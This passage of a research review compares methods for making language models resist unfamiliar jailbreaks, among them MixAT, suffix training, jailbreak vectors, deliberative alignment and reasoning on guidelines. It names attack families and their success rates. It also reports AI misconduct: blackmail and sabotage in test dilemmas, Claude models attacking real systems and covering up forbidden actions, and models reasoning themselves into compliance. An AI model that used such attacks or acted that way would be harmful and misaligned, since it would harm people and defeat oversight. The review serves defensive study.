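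### Adding worded attacks back in

MixAT, the method behind *MIXAT* (2025), gives up part of the premise. Its developers argue that perturbing a plain request cannot imitate a thorough rewording, because the perturbation is too small to get that far. They therefore reword the request first. For about half of the training batches, a language model rewrites each harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, taken from the PAP attack. The program then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten request, as in continuous training. In symbols, the attacker can reach

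$$\mathcal{R}(x)+\mathcal{B}(0,\epsilon)$$

where $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of rewordings of $x$ and $\mathcal{B}(0,\epsilon)$ is the set of perturbations no larger than $\epsilon$. The other batches perturb the plain request.

The comparison below is for Zephyr-7B. Each attack column gives the percentage of 40 HarmBench requests on which the attack worked, so one request equals 2.5 percentage points. The worst-case column also counts plain requests.

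| Training | GCG | Hand-written jailbreaks | AutoDAN | PAP | TAP | PAIR | Worst case | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85 | 100 | 90 | 87.5 | 85 | 97.5 | 100 | 98.8 |
| R2D2 (GCG suffixes) | 0 | 45 | 7.5 | 65 | 15 | 7.5 | 77.5 | 33.6 |
| Continuous | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 70 | 50.8 |
| Latent, KL version | 45 | 80 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 85 | 85 | 97.5 | 93.2 |
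| Latent, SFT version | 20 | 15 | 2.5 | 30 | 30 | 27.5 | 52.5 | 38.4 |
| PAP rewordings only | 55 | 57.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| Continuous and PAP in alternation | 10 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 10 | 15 | 22.5 | 47.2 |
| MixAT | 12.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 74.0 |

(The two latent versions differ in how they keep the model useful.)

Continuous training and training on PAP rewordings fail on different attacks. The continuously trained model resists GCG and hand-written jailbreaks, but PAP, TAP and PAIR succeed on about two requests in five. The model trained on rewordings resists PAP and TAP, and mostly resists PAIR, but GCG and hand-written jailbreaks each succeed on more than half of the requests. If all these attacks exploited one weakness and either kind of training repaired it, the model trained that way should have resisted all of them. The table suggests that the attacks exploit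 at least two weaknesses, or one that neither method repairs completely.

MixAT did better than alternating between the two kinds of training, so applying a perturbation to a reworded request teaches the model something that training on each separately does not. TAP and PAIR had success rates of zero against MixAT, but they are not entirely unfamiliar attacks, since both have a language model reword the request, much as PAP does. GCG is less like the training attacks and remains MixAT's main weakness. Making GCG suffixes 10% of the training examples reduced GCG's success rate from 12.5% to 2.5%, but increased training time on the same hardware from about two hours to 16.

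Updating the attacks as the model changes during training also matters. On Llama3-8B, generating all the training attacks in advance against the original model raised MixAT's worst-case rate from 25% to 52.5%. Supporters of self-play rely on the same effect.

MixAT causes much more over-refusal in some models than in others. With MixAT, Zephyr still answered 74% of harmless XSTest prompts, but the share answered fell from 98% to 40% on Llama3-8B and from 99.2% to 40.4% on Qwen2.5-14B. The gain on those two models therefore does not count as broad robustness in the sense used here. The low worst-case rates also did not last, because Hu and colleagues' inpainting attack later broke MixAT and the other defences of this kind on most requests.

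The results for latent training depend heavily on tuning. The version of Llama3-8B that its developers released had a worst-case rate of 40%. When the *MIXAT* researchers retrained it with the public code, the rate was 67.5%.

### Short suffixes in training, long ones in the attack

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, asked whether training on short adversarial suffixes protects a model against longer ones. A longer suffix is stronger because the attacker can choose more tokens, but the method and position are the same, so the attack is only mildly new and sits on the second rung of the ladder of unseen attacks. Fu, Ding and colleagues conclude that training on suffixes of length proportional to $\sqrt{M}$ is enough to resist suffixes of length $M$.

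The proof is for a much simpler system than a chatbot. Each prompt contains $N$ worked examples, each a list $x_i$ of $d$ numbers with the answer $y_i=w\cdot x_i$. The hidden vector $w$ is the same throughout a prompt but changes between prompts. The prompt ends with a new list, and the model must predict its answer from the examples. The model is a transformer with one attention layer and without the usual nonlinear step. The attacker adds $M$ more examples after the original $N$ and may shift the list in each added example by a distance of up to $\epsilon$, which makes these examples misleading.

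Suppose that the model trains against $M_{\text{train}}$ misleading examples and then faces $M_{\text{test}}$. Fu and colleagues show that its average squared error under attack is at most

$$O(d)+O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right)+O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

The notation $O(\cdot)$ leaves out constant factors. Only the last term depends on the suffixes, and the fraction in it is the fourth power of $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$. If an attacker uses 100 misleading examples and the model trained against 10, the fraction is $100^2/10^4=1$. If the attacker's suffix becomes four times as long, with 400 examples, doubling the training suffix to 20 keeps the fraction at 1.

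The "10" in this example holds only up to a constant that the theorem doesn't supply, so developers can't use it to choose a number of tokens. The bound describes how the error scales, and its factor of $N^2$ means the error it permits may be large. The proof assumes that the suffix is not much longer than the original prompt and that $\epsilon$ grows with $\sqrt{d}$. It also applies to training on a simplified loss that is never smaller than the real one. The attacker in the proof wants any wrong prediction, whereas a jailbreaker wants a particular kind of answer.

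Fu and colleagues trained five chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters against GCG suffixes of between 5 and 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of up to 120 tokens. GCG's success rate rose with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$, where $M_{\text{test}}$ and $M_{\text{train}}$ are the suffix lengths used in the attack and in training. The correlation was above 0.7 on every model. Training on 20 tokens reduced the success rate by at least 30%, even for the longest suffixes. For BEAST and another suffix attack, the relationship held on only some of the models. The other two suffix attacks almost never worked after training, so their success rates varied too little to test the relationship.

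They also tried two attacks that use no suffix, which test more directly whether attacks share a weakness. DeepInception, the nested-fiction attack, had succeeded on 76% of requests to Vicuna-7B and 89% of those to Qwen2.5-7B. After the models were trained on 20-token suffixes, it never succeeded on either. This looks like good evidence for a shared weakness, because gibberish suffixes and science-fiction stories have little in common as text, but the result would be the same if training had made the models more likely to refuse any strange prompt. Fu and colleagues checked usefulness on ordinary instructions, which would not reveal whether the models refuse harmless requests that look suspicious.

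The success rate of PAIR, an attack that doesn't use suffixes, fell from 84% to 53% on Vicuna and from 71% to 20% on Qwen after training on suffixes of just five tokens. Training on 50-token suffixes did no better, with rates of 55% and 26%, so the protection against PAIR doesn't come from learning to resist long suffixes. Fu and colleagues suggest that attacks with and without suffixes may work by different mechanisms.

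### Do different jailbreaks change the same thing?

Two teams have looked for the shared weakness inside models and reached conclusions that seem to conflict.

Ball and colleagues tested 26 types of jailbreak on seven chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked, they ran the same requests with and without the jailbreak and took the difference between the middle-layer hidden states at the last token of the prompt. They averaged this difference over 282 pairs to get that type's jailbreak vector. On the four models that were easier to jailbreak, the vectors all pointed in broadly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity between 0.49 and 0.66 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Vectors for happiness and for an unsuccessful translation into Italian were much less similar to the rest.

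They then reran prompts that had jailbroken a model, this time subtracting the vector of one jailbreak type from the hidden states at every token. On the same four models, at most 14% of the jailbreaks still worked, averaged over types, whichever vector they subtracted, even though most of the prompts used a different jailbreak type from the one that supplied the vector. When they subtracted a random vector of the same length, 57% to 71% still worked. The vector from GCG's gibberish stopped nearly all the jailbreaks on the three models where they tried it. Results on three Llama models were in the same direction, but came from at most 50 prompts per model.

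To find out what the vectors have in common, Ball and colleagues built a harmfulness vector from pairs of harmful requests and harmless rewrites. Successful jailbreaks moved the hidden states away from it, as if the request had become less harmful. Subtracting the jailbreak vectors worked much less well once the researchers had removed the harmfulness component from them. The share of jailbreaks that still worked rose from 2% to 48% on Vicuna 13B and from 0% to 58% on Llama 2 13B, but only from 5% to 7% on MPT 7B. Suppressing the harm signal therefore seems to explain much, but not all, of how these jailbreaks work on most of the models.

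Some of this could simply be the result of a general push towards refusal, which would stop any jailbreak, however it worked. The jailbreak vectors point away from harmfulness, so subtracting one pushes the model towards harmfulness, and Ball and colleagues show that adding the harmfulness vector makes a model refuse harmless questions. Subtracting jailbreak vectors also took 16 percentage points off the MMLU score of Qwen 14B, the model with the cleanest results. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. However, adding the vectors made the models comply with harmful requests far more often than adding random vectors did, as one would expect if the jailbreak vectors capture something that jailbreaks really do.

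Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts, made with 35 attack methods, on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict whether an attempt would succeed, using the model's hidden state at the last token of the prompt. On attack methods that were in the training set, the probes were right at least 70% of the time, and more than 80% on three of the models.

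Kirch and colleagues then repeated the training, each time leaving out one of the ten most successful attack methods. On four models, the probes' average accuracy on the missing method was between 41% and 64%, where guessing would give 50%. On Ministral 8B, which had no safety fine-tuning, it was between 74% and 79%. They conclude that different attacks exploit different features, though they allow that a universal feature might exist in a form their probes can't detect.

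These findings are more compatible than they look, because the teams measured different things. A jailbreak vector captures the difference between a request with a jailbreak and the same request without one, while a probe distinguishes jailbreaks that work from those that don't. If every prompt in a family weakens the harm signal by a similar amount, the vector will show this clearly, but the signal won't help a probe predict which of those prompts will succeed. Ball and colleagues report a very similar pattern, in which writing the answer as a poem weakened the harm signal more than most other jailbreaks did but worked on only 33% of requests to Vicuna 13B, compared with 97% for a role-play called AIM.

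A probe learns a cut-off as well as a direction, so it can also fail on a new family whose prompts are all shifted along that direction. It can then rank the prompts correctly and still put most of them on the wrong side of the cut-off. Accuracies below 50% may be a sign of this.

Kirch and colleagues' interventions give mixed evidence for a shared weakness. They used the probes to push hidden states towards failed jailbreaks, then tested the models on 100 plain harmful requests. The best type of probe reduced compliance from 21% to 4.8%. Features learned from jailbreaks therefore affected requests that contained no jailbreak, which suggests that the attacks have something in common. But linear probes, which use a single direction, reduced compliance only to 15.2%. The most likely explanation for both studies' results is that many attacks weaken a common signal, and that each family also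 has effects of its own. Training against the loss of that signal should then help against many attacks without fully stopping any particular family, much as in the comparison on Zephyr.

### Training on plain requests alone

If attacks share an internal weakness, a model might learn to resist them without being trained on any. *AttentionSwitch* is the best test of this so far. It rejected about 96% of attacks on average when fitted only on plain harmful requests, almost the same as when it was also fitted on hand-written jailbreaks and GCG attacks.

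The method keeps the model's weights fixed, selects a fifth of the attention heads, and learns to scale each one's output by a factor between one fifth and five, depending on the token the head is processing. This adds only tens of thousands of parameters to a model with billions. The training set had 15 harmful requests paired with refusals and 15 harmless ones paired with the model's usual answers. The mixed version also had 15 harmful examples, five of each kind, so the comparison holds their number constant.

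The average rejection rate of 96% is less impressive because the undefended models already rejected 71% of the same prompts. The number of attacks is also misleading, since six of the nine use gradients to find strings of tokens, as GCG does, and one is the plain request. The table groups the attacks and averages the rejection rates over five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

| Attack | Undefended | Fitted on plain requests only |
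|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 90.4% | 99.3% |
| Optimised strings (six attacks) | 74.1% | 96.7% |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 57.2% | 94.4% |
| PAIR | 48.9% | 93.8% |

None of the attacks below the top row appeared in the training examples. But the researchers tuned the method's settings on a validation set that included hand-written jailbreaks and GCG, so PAIR is the only attack from a separate family that was used in neither training nor tuning. It also shows the largest gain. Refusal of harmless XSTest prompts rose only from 8.6% to 10.3%, so a general increase in caution can't explain much of the improvement.

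Models given ordinary fine-tuning on 30 mixed examples rejected 96.1% of attacks, almost the same as with AttentionSwitch, but they gave helpful answers to only 25% of ordinary harmless prompts, compared with 98% with AttentionSwitch. AttentionSwitch can hardly have taught the models what harm is, because it used so few examples and could change so little of the model. It more likely amplified attention heads that already represented the harm in these disguised requests.

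The gain shrinks when the attacker can adapt to the defence. The rejection rate was 93.8% for the PAIR prompts in the table, which were not written against the defended models. It fell to 81.5% when PAIR could query a defended model and revise its prompts. For GCG suffixes optimised against the defence, the rate was 88.9%, but it varied much more between models, with 98% on Llama-3.1-8B and 71% on DeepSeek-7B.

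The tests also include no ciphers, rare languages, past-tense questions or long conversations, which would be the hardest cases for this view. Ball and colleagues excluded Base64 and multi-turn attacks from their study too. An optimised suffix leaves the harmful request in plain text, so the model has a signal of harm that a defence can strengthen. If a model can interpret an encoded request well enough to answer it but never detects the harm, a defence may have no such signal to strengthen.

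## The view that models must learn the reasons for refusing

Another view is that the answers in safety training matter as much as the prompts. If developers pair every harmful request with the same short apology, a model can do well in training by linking surface cues to the apology. Answers that explain why each request is harmful may instead teach the model a way of judging requests that also works on new wordings. Another argument for this view is that a model that works in steps could decode an encoded request first, then judge the result as it would a plain request.

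Supporters claim that explanations are better training data than bare refusals, and that a model resists attacks better when it writes out its reasoning before it answers. Either claim could be true without the other.

### Deliberative alignment

The best-known method of this kind comes from OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024). OpenAI blamed many safety failures on models having to answer at once, even in hard cases, and having to work out the rules from labelled examples. Developers used their written rules only to label or rate answers, so the model never trained on the rules themselves.

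OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data. It then gives the model prompts and the safety rules for the relevant kind of harm, and the model writes its reasoning and an answer. Another model, also given the rules, filters the results. OpenAI then deletes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the filtered examples, so the model has to learn what the rules are as well as how to apply them. Finally, OpenAI trains the model with reinforcement learning, using the filtering model to score its answers.

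In OpenAI's published example, a user writes to the o1 model in ROT13, a letter-substitution cipher, and asks how to take payments that the police can't trace. o1 decodes the request in its private reasoning, notes that the user is trying to trick it, goes through the relevant policy, and then refuses.

OpenAI reports that o1 struck a better balance than GPT-4o and other companies' models between resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless prompts, and that the training generalized strongly to unfamiliar situations. But o1 differs from those models in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much the safety training contributed. OpenAI also says it aligned its o-series models with this training, yet two early ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, failed on about four fifths of requests in the past-tense study.

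### Sampling many answers from a refusal-trained model

In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked whether ordinary refusal training fails on unfamiliar attacks because models lack the knowledge to recognize a disguised request as harmful, or because they have that knowledge and don't use it.

The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, which had no safety training, on refusals and helpful answers written by GPT-4o. They used a small training set of 800 harmful and 2,500 harmless requests, and a large one of 5,000 harmful and 30,000 harmless requests. All the harmful requests were plainly worded. The researchers then tested the model on plain requests and on four attack families that were absent from training.

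They scored each attack in two ways. In the usual test, the model gives one answer, choosing the most likely token at each step. In the other, called best-of-N, the model gives N answers with some randomness, and the attack counts as a failure if even one of them is safe. A classifier, Llama Guard 3, decided which answers were safe. These are the attack success rates, as shares of requests, for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the large set:

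| Attack | One answer | Best of 8 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3.5% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 45.5% | 20.5% | 5.0% |
| SelfCipher (a role-play about a secret code) | 58.0% | 34.0% | 16.5% |
| Past tense | 50.0% | 32.0% | 20.0% |
| Persuasion | 92.0% | 64.0% | 32.0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has enough knowledge about safety to handle these attacks, but that refusal training doesn't reliably make the model use it.

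That reading is generous, because a model that gave harmful answers to each request 95% of the time would still have a 96% chance of passing the test by giving at least one safe answer in 64 tries. A safe answer may also not reflect knowledge. A model with heavy refusal training might apologise occasionally whatever the prompt, and random sampling sometimes produces text that is harmless only because it is off topic. A useful control would be to count how often the same model refuses harmless requests at least once in 64 tries.

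For persuasion, safe answers seem to have been very rare on many requests. About a third of the requests got no safe answer in 64 attempts. If each answer to a request had a 5% chance of being safe, all 64 would be unsafe only 4% of the time.

Best-of-N also gives the defender an advantage that no deployed model has. A user normally sees one answer, and an attacker who gets a refusal can ask again. To benefit from the model's safe answers, a developer would have to generate several answers and pick a safe one, which requires a way to tell which are safe.

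Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tried to do this without an outside judge. They used a version of deliberative alignment in which larger reasoning models wrote the training examples for six small open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The small models learned to reason about safety but still gave many harmful answers. When the researchers sampled eight answers per prompt, a good share of the prompts that had produced a harmful answer produced safe answers more than half the time.

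Choosing the answer in which the model was most confident, a method that works well in mathematics, raised the attack success rate by between 46% and 87%, depending on the benchmark. Harmful answers tended to produce hidden states closer to those of the original model, before safety training, which suggests that its old behavior persisted despite the new reasoning. Choosing the answer whose hidden state was furthest from the original model's reduced the attack success rate by 28% on DAN, 31% on WildJailbreak and 35% on StrongREJECT, but it also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about 11%.

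### Training on guidelines

Wang and colleagues propose training models on reasoning. They give GPT-4o a harmful request and written guidelines, and it produces a chain of reasoning and a final answer. Under the guidelines, GPT-4o must break the problem into steps, consider it from several angles, comment on its progress, and give each step a safety score between 0 and 1. Before answering, it must find the lowest score and use it to decide whether to refuse.

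Two other models filter the results, one checking that the reasoning follows the guidelines and the other that the answer is a refusal. The researchers then remove the guidelines from the prompt and train the model to produce the reasoning and the answer from the request alone, although users see only the answer.

The table compares this with ordinary refusal training on the same harmful requests. It gives attack success rates for the 8-billion-parameter model when it answers once.

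| Attack | Refusals, small set | Refusals, large set | Reasoning, small set | Reasoning, large set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 7.5% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 31.5% | 45.5% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| SelfCipher | 50.0% | 58.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Past tense | 66.0% | 50.0% | 19.0% | 17.0% |
| Persuasion | 84.0% | 92.0% | 72.0% | 44.0% |

With the large set, the average over the four unfamiliar attacks is 61% for refusal training and 16% for reasoning. On a 70-billion-parameter model, the averages are 69% and 15%. Neither kind of training included any of these attacks, and the harmful requests were the same, so the difference must come from the training answers or from the extra reasoning the model does before it replies.

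Adding more plain refusals made the model weaker against three of the four attacks. However, harmful requests made up 24% of the small training set and only 14% of the large one. This difference weakens the evidence that quantity doesn't help, because the past-tense study found that the share of refusals in the training data matters a great deal.

In a further experiment on the small set, the researchers added the guidelines one at a time. With step-by-step reasoning alone, hand-written jailbreaks worked on 30% of requests, hardly better than the 31.5% for plain refusals. Adding the comments and safety scores reduced this to 11%, and making the answer depend on the lowest score reduced it to 4.5%. Without that last rule, the model could give its own reasoning a safety score of 0.0 and still write the harmful answer. For SelfCipher, however, step-by-step reasoning alone cut the success rate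 from 50% to 2.5%.

The quality of the explanations mattered too. When a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote them instead of GPT-4o, the trained model answered 18% of plain harmful requests and 64% of past-tense ones. Both rates were higher than with ordinary refusal training.

An earlier version of the paper, *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge* (2025), linked the two hardest attacks to topics that the guidelines didn't yet cover. It matched past-tense attacks to historical context and persuasion attacks to the user's intent, and predicted that adding guidelines on these topics would help. The later version tested a broader set of guidelines, including one on recognising intent. The success rate of past-tense attacks fell from 17% to 12%, and that of persuasion attacks fell from 44% to 30%. The prediction held, though the effect was modest. However,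 researchers who add guidelines after seeing which attacks succeed are no longer testing on attacks unknown to them.

The same is true of their result on PAIR. The attack at first worked on 68% of requests to the smaller reasoning model and 58% to the larger. They noticed that most successful prompts invented a role or scenario, so they put a guideline about this before each prompt at test time, and the rates fell to 14% and 4%. The refusal-trained models, given the same guideline, stayed at 96% and 84%. This may be the best evidence in the study that the reasoning models had learned something general, because they could apply a new written principle without further training. The PAIR test doesn't measure whether the guideline also made them refuse harmless role-play.

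Most of these comparisons start from a model with no earlier safety training, which makes refusal training easy to beat. Wang and colleagues also applied their method to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already safety-trained, and compared it with two methods that act on hidden states:

| Model | Past tense | Persuasion | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 21% | 32% | 95% |
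| With guideline reasoning | 6% | 26% | 92% |
| With latent adversarial training | 2% | 2% | 80% |
| With circuit breakers | 2% | 4% | 99% |

(Circuit breakers did so well on XSTest partly because their training data included it.)

Here the gain on persuasion is small, and both other methods resist the attacks better. Guideline reasoning causes less over-refusal than latent adversarial training. The researchers also found that combining their method with circuit breakers worked better than either alone. All of their figures call for caution because Llama Guard 3 both filtered the training answers and did most of the judging in the tests. The model could have learned to give harmful answers that Llama Guard 3 fails to detect, and the tests could have missed them too.

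### Why the two approaches may meet

Wang and colleagues explain their results with a standard inequality from the theory of learning across domains, which they state informally:

$$\epsilon_{\text{test}}\;\le\;\epsilon_{\text{train}}+d(p_{\text{train}},p_{\text{test}})+\lambda$$

The error on new attacks, $\epsilon_{\text{test}}$, is at most the error on familiar requests, $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$, plus two terms, $d$ and $\lambda$. The first, $d$, is the distance between the model's internal representations of the two kinds of prompt, and $\lambda$ is error that this kind of model can't avoid. The refusal-trained model had an error of 3.5% on familiar requests and 92% on persuasion attacks, so $d$ and $\lambda$ must add up to at least 88.5 percentage points.

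To see whether $d$ was the cause, the researchers plotted the models' hidden states in two dimensions. In the refusal-trained model, plain harmful requests formed a separate group, but disguised ones were mixed in with harmless requests. In the reasoning model, nearly all the attacks were apart from the harmless requests and close to the plain harmful ones. The plots for latent adversarial training and circuit breakers looked much like the reasoning model's. This suggests that training on reasons and training on hidden states may fix the same problem, although a two-dimensional plot does not measure $d$.

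### Teaching Claude Why

Anthropic has run the most careful comparison of training with and without reasons. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied the model's own misconduct, using fictional dilemmas in which Claude could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. No user was trying to jailbreak the model, so the results don't directly measure resistance to attack. They are relevant to this view because they show how far different kinds of safety training generalize.

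The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured its average rate of misconduct over the three kinds of dilemma:

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it also reasons about its values | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
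| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | 1% |

The assistant behaves well in every example in the second and third rows. To produce the better dataset, the researchers gave Claude extra instructions about ethics while it wrote the examples, then deleted the instructions before training. Training on examples of good conduct alone lowered the rate by about a third, and training on examples that also included reasons lowered it by more than four fifths.

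The advice dataset resembles the test less. In it, a user describes a situation in which breaking a rule or dodging oversight would achieve something reasonable, and Claude gives advice. Claude faces no dilemma itself and has no tools to act with. Yet training on this dataset worked as well as training on one 28 times its size that closely resembled the test. The effect depended on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, misconduct was 19%, so the topic of the conversations contributed very little.

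On a separate automated audit that covers many kinds of misbehaviour, training on dilemmas like those in the test did not improve results, while the model trained on advice scored best. Kutasov and colleagues saw the same pattern in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was trained on such dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

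They got further gains by training a model on documents about the constitution and invented stories in which AIs behave well, rather than on conversations. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding varied system prompts and unused tools to ordinary safety exercises also helped a little, which gives some support to the case for wider coverage.

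These training examples gave reasons in the answers themselves and included no private reasoning beforehand. The study is therefore evidence that explanations make good training data, but it leaves open whether models need to reason before they reply. The researchers do not recommend training on explanations for every problem, and they think it sensible to train directly on a narrow one, such as a specific jailbreak.

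Later assessments from the same company are less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude models had by then attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. In a post about these cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It found no single cause, but it found that biased reasoning had become less common in successive models, and it suspects that newer alignment training is the reason.

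Training with reasons generalized further than training on conduct alone, but the audit that showed this covered a finite set of scenarios, and the same kind of audit later missed serious problems. A model can score better on held-out tests and still have such problems, so a good result on five unfamiliar jailbreaks deserves similar caution.

### When reasoning leads to compliance

Reasoning can also talk a model into helping. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied open models whose developers had trained them to reason about mathematics, science or code. They gave each model 313 plainly worded harmful requests, with no jailbreak. Before the reasoning training, the models had given harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests. Afterwards, they did so for between 60% and 95%. (The researchers counted an answer as harmful from a low point on a five-point scale, which may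 inflate these figures.)

In 20% to 60% of the harmful cases, the models produced their own innocent explanation for the request. For example, when asked how to steal credit card details, one model suggested that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences, although nothing in the request indicated this. Others treated the question as hypothetical or as material for a story. People use the same framings in persuasion and role-play jailbreaks.

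The models could still recognise harm. In more than 85% of the cases with an excuse, the reasoning had already described the request as harmful or illegal, and when the researchers asked whether the requests were safe, the models they tested classified 95% to 99% of them correctly. Yong and Bach found that the signal for harm inside one model weakened after the excuse, and that strengthening it at that point made the model's answers less harmful. A model's own reasoning can therefore weaken the harm signal, as Ball and colleagues found jailbreak prompts do.

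This counts against any version of the view that says reasoning itself protects a model, but it fits the narrower claim that models need practice in reasoning about safety. Adding just 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training data produced a model that refused more than 95% of the harmful requests and was still good at mathematics. However, those requests were undisguised, and Yong and Bach cite several attacks that exploit the reasoning of models trained to reason about safety.

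An attacker can supply an excuse for complying, or even the reasoning itself. Fake chain-of-thought attacks, which supply the reasoning, nearly always succeeded against GPT-5.1, a model that reasons before it answers. OpenAI responded by training on the attack, which supporters of this view had hoped would be needed less often.

Written reasoning may also matter less in the newest models. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If more of the computation that determines an answer is missing from the text, training a model to write good reasons could improve the reasons more than the decisions. The experiments by Wang, by Yong and Bach, and by Pathmanathan and Huang all used open models from 2025 or earlier.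 To measure the effect in a 2026 frontier model, researchers would have to run the same attacks with its reasoning on and off, and count refusals of harmless requests in both conditions.

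## Which mix and order of variants produces breadth? Evidence from immunology

Developers who train a model on several attack families must decide whether to mix them from the start or introduce them one after another. Vaccine researchers face much the same decision with variants of a virus. They have studied it through simulations, the mutations of individual antibodies and, in 2026, vaccine trials in macaques and people.

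### How antibodies improve

B cells are the white blood cells that make antibodies, and each one carries its own antibody on its surface as a receptor. After an infection or a vaccination, B cells that bind some part of the virus gather in germinal centres, temporary structures in the lymph nodes, where they undergo affinity maturation. The cells divide, and their antibody genes mutate quickly. The altered receptors then bind, well or badly, to pieces of virus that other cells display. A B cell that binds well captures more of these pieces and shows fragments of them to helper T cells, whose signals keep it alive. Most cells that bind badly die, and most of the survivors go through the cycle again. *Optimal Sequential Immunization Can Focus Antibody Responses against Diversity Loss and Distraction* (Shenshen Wang, 2017) reports that binding can become up to 1,000 times stronger within a few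 weeks.

Real selection is less strict than outlined above. Nakarin and Sprenger (2025), in *A paradigm shift in simulating affinity maturation to elicit broadly neutralizing antibodies*, review evidence that many weaker binders also persist in germinal centres. This preserves variety, and they think it gives rare broad antibodies a chance to emerge.

Nothing in the process selects directly for breadth. A B cell survives by binding the version of the virus it encounters, and the easiest parts to bind often differ between strains. HIV is an extreme case. Parts of its surface protein, Env, have to stay nearly constant for the virus to enter cells, but sugars and variable loops hinder antibodies from binding them. Env also has what Wang calls distracting epitopes. An epitope is the patch that an antibody binds, and these are easy to reach but contain nothing conserved. Bull and Burnett (2026)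 note in *Engineering Antibody Evolution*, a commentary on recent vaccine research, that only a minority of people with HIV develop broadly neutralizing antibodies, and that it usually takes years.

### A toy example with three variants

In Wang's model, the strength with which an antibody binds variant $j$ is

$$E_j=\sum_{k=1}^{M}h_k\,s_{kj}+\sum_{k=M+1}^{N}h_k$$

where $h_k$ is the strength of the antibody's contact with site $k$ of the epitope. The first sum covers the variable sites, and $s_{kj}$ is $1$ if variant $j$ has the usual form of the site and $-1$ if it has a mutation there. The second sum covers the conserved sites, which are the same in every variant. A strong contact with a variable site therefore helps against some variants and does equal harm against others, while a contact with a conserved site always helps.

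In a made-up example, a virus has two variable sites. A B cell's total score on the conserved sites is $c$, and its scores on the usual forms of the variable sites are $h_1$ and $h_2$. A mutation at a variable site reverses the sign of that site's score. Variant A has the usual form of both variable sites, variant B has a mutation at the first, and variant C has a mutation at the second. The B cell therefore scores $c+h_1+h_2$ against A, $c-h_1+h_2$ against B and $c+h_1-h_2$ against C. It survives a round if it scores at least 4 against the variant it meets.

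| B cell | $c$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Score against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Specialist, after A | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Cell with a better core, after A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| The same lineage, after B | 6 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| The same lineage, after C | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Immunizing with A alone produces the cells in both the second and third rows. One has improved variable contacts and the other has improved conserved contacts, but they score the same against A, so more of A will not separate them. Variant B separates them because the cell with improved variable contacts scores 2 against it and dies, while the cell with improved conserved contacts scores exactly 4 and lives.

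Wang also assumes that an antibody that binds the variable sites less tightly can often reach further into the conserved core, because the variable parts block access to it. Suppose each mutation that does this moves one point from $h_1$ to $c$. The score against B then rises by two, and the other scores stay the same. After two of these mutations the cell is ready for C, and two more at the second site give it the same score against all three variants.

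Starting with a cocktail of all three variants works badly. If each cell meets one variant at random per round, the founder survives only when it meets A, so its chance of lasting the two rounds in which it might pick up two mutations is one in nine. If it meets all three at once, it survives, but there is almost no selection for breadth. In Wang's model, a cell's success depends on the sum of $e^{E_j}$ over the variants it meets (assuming equal doses and convenient units). The founder's sum is about 418, and 96% of that comes from A. One more point against A would add 693 to the sum, compared with 13 for one more point against B.

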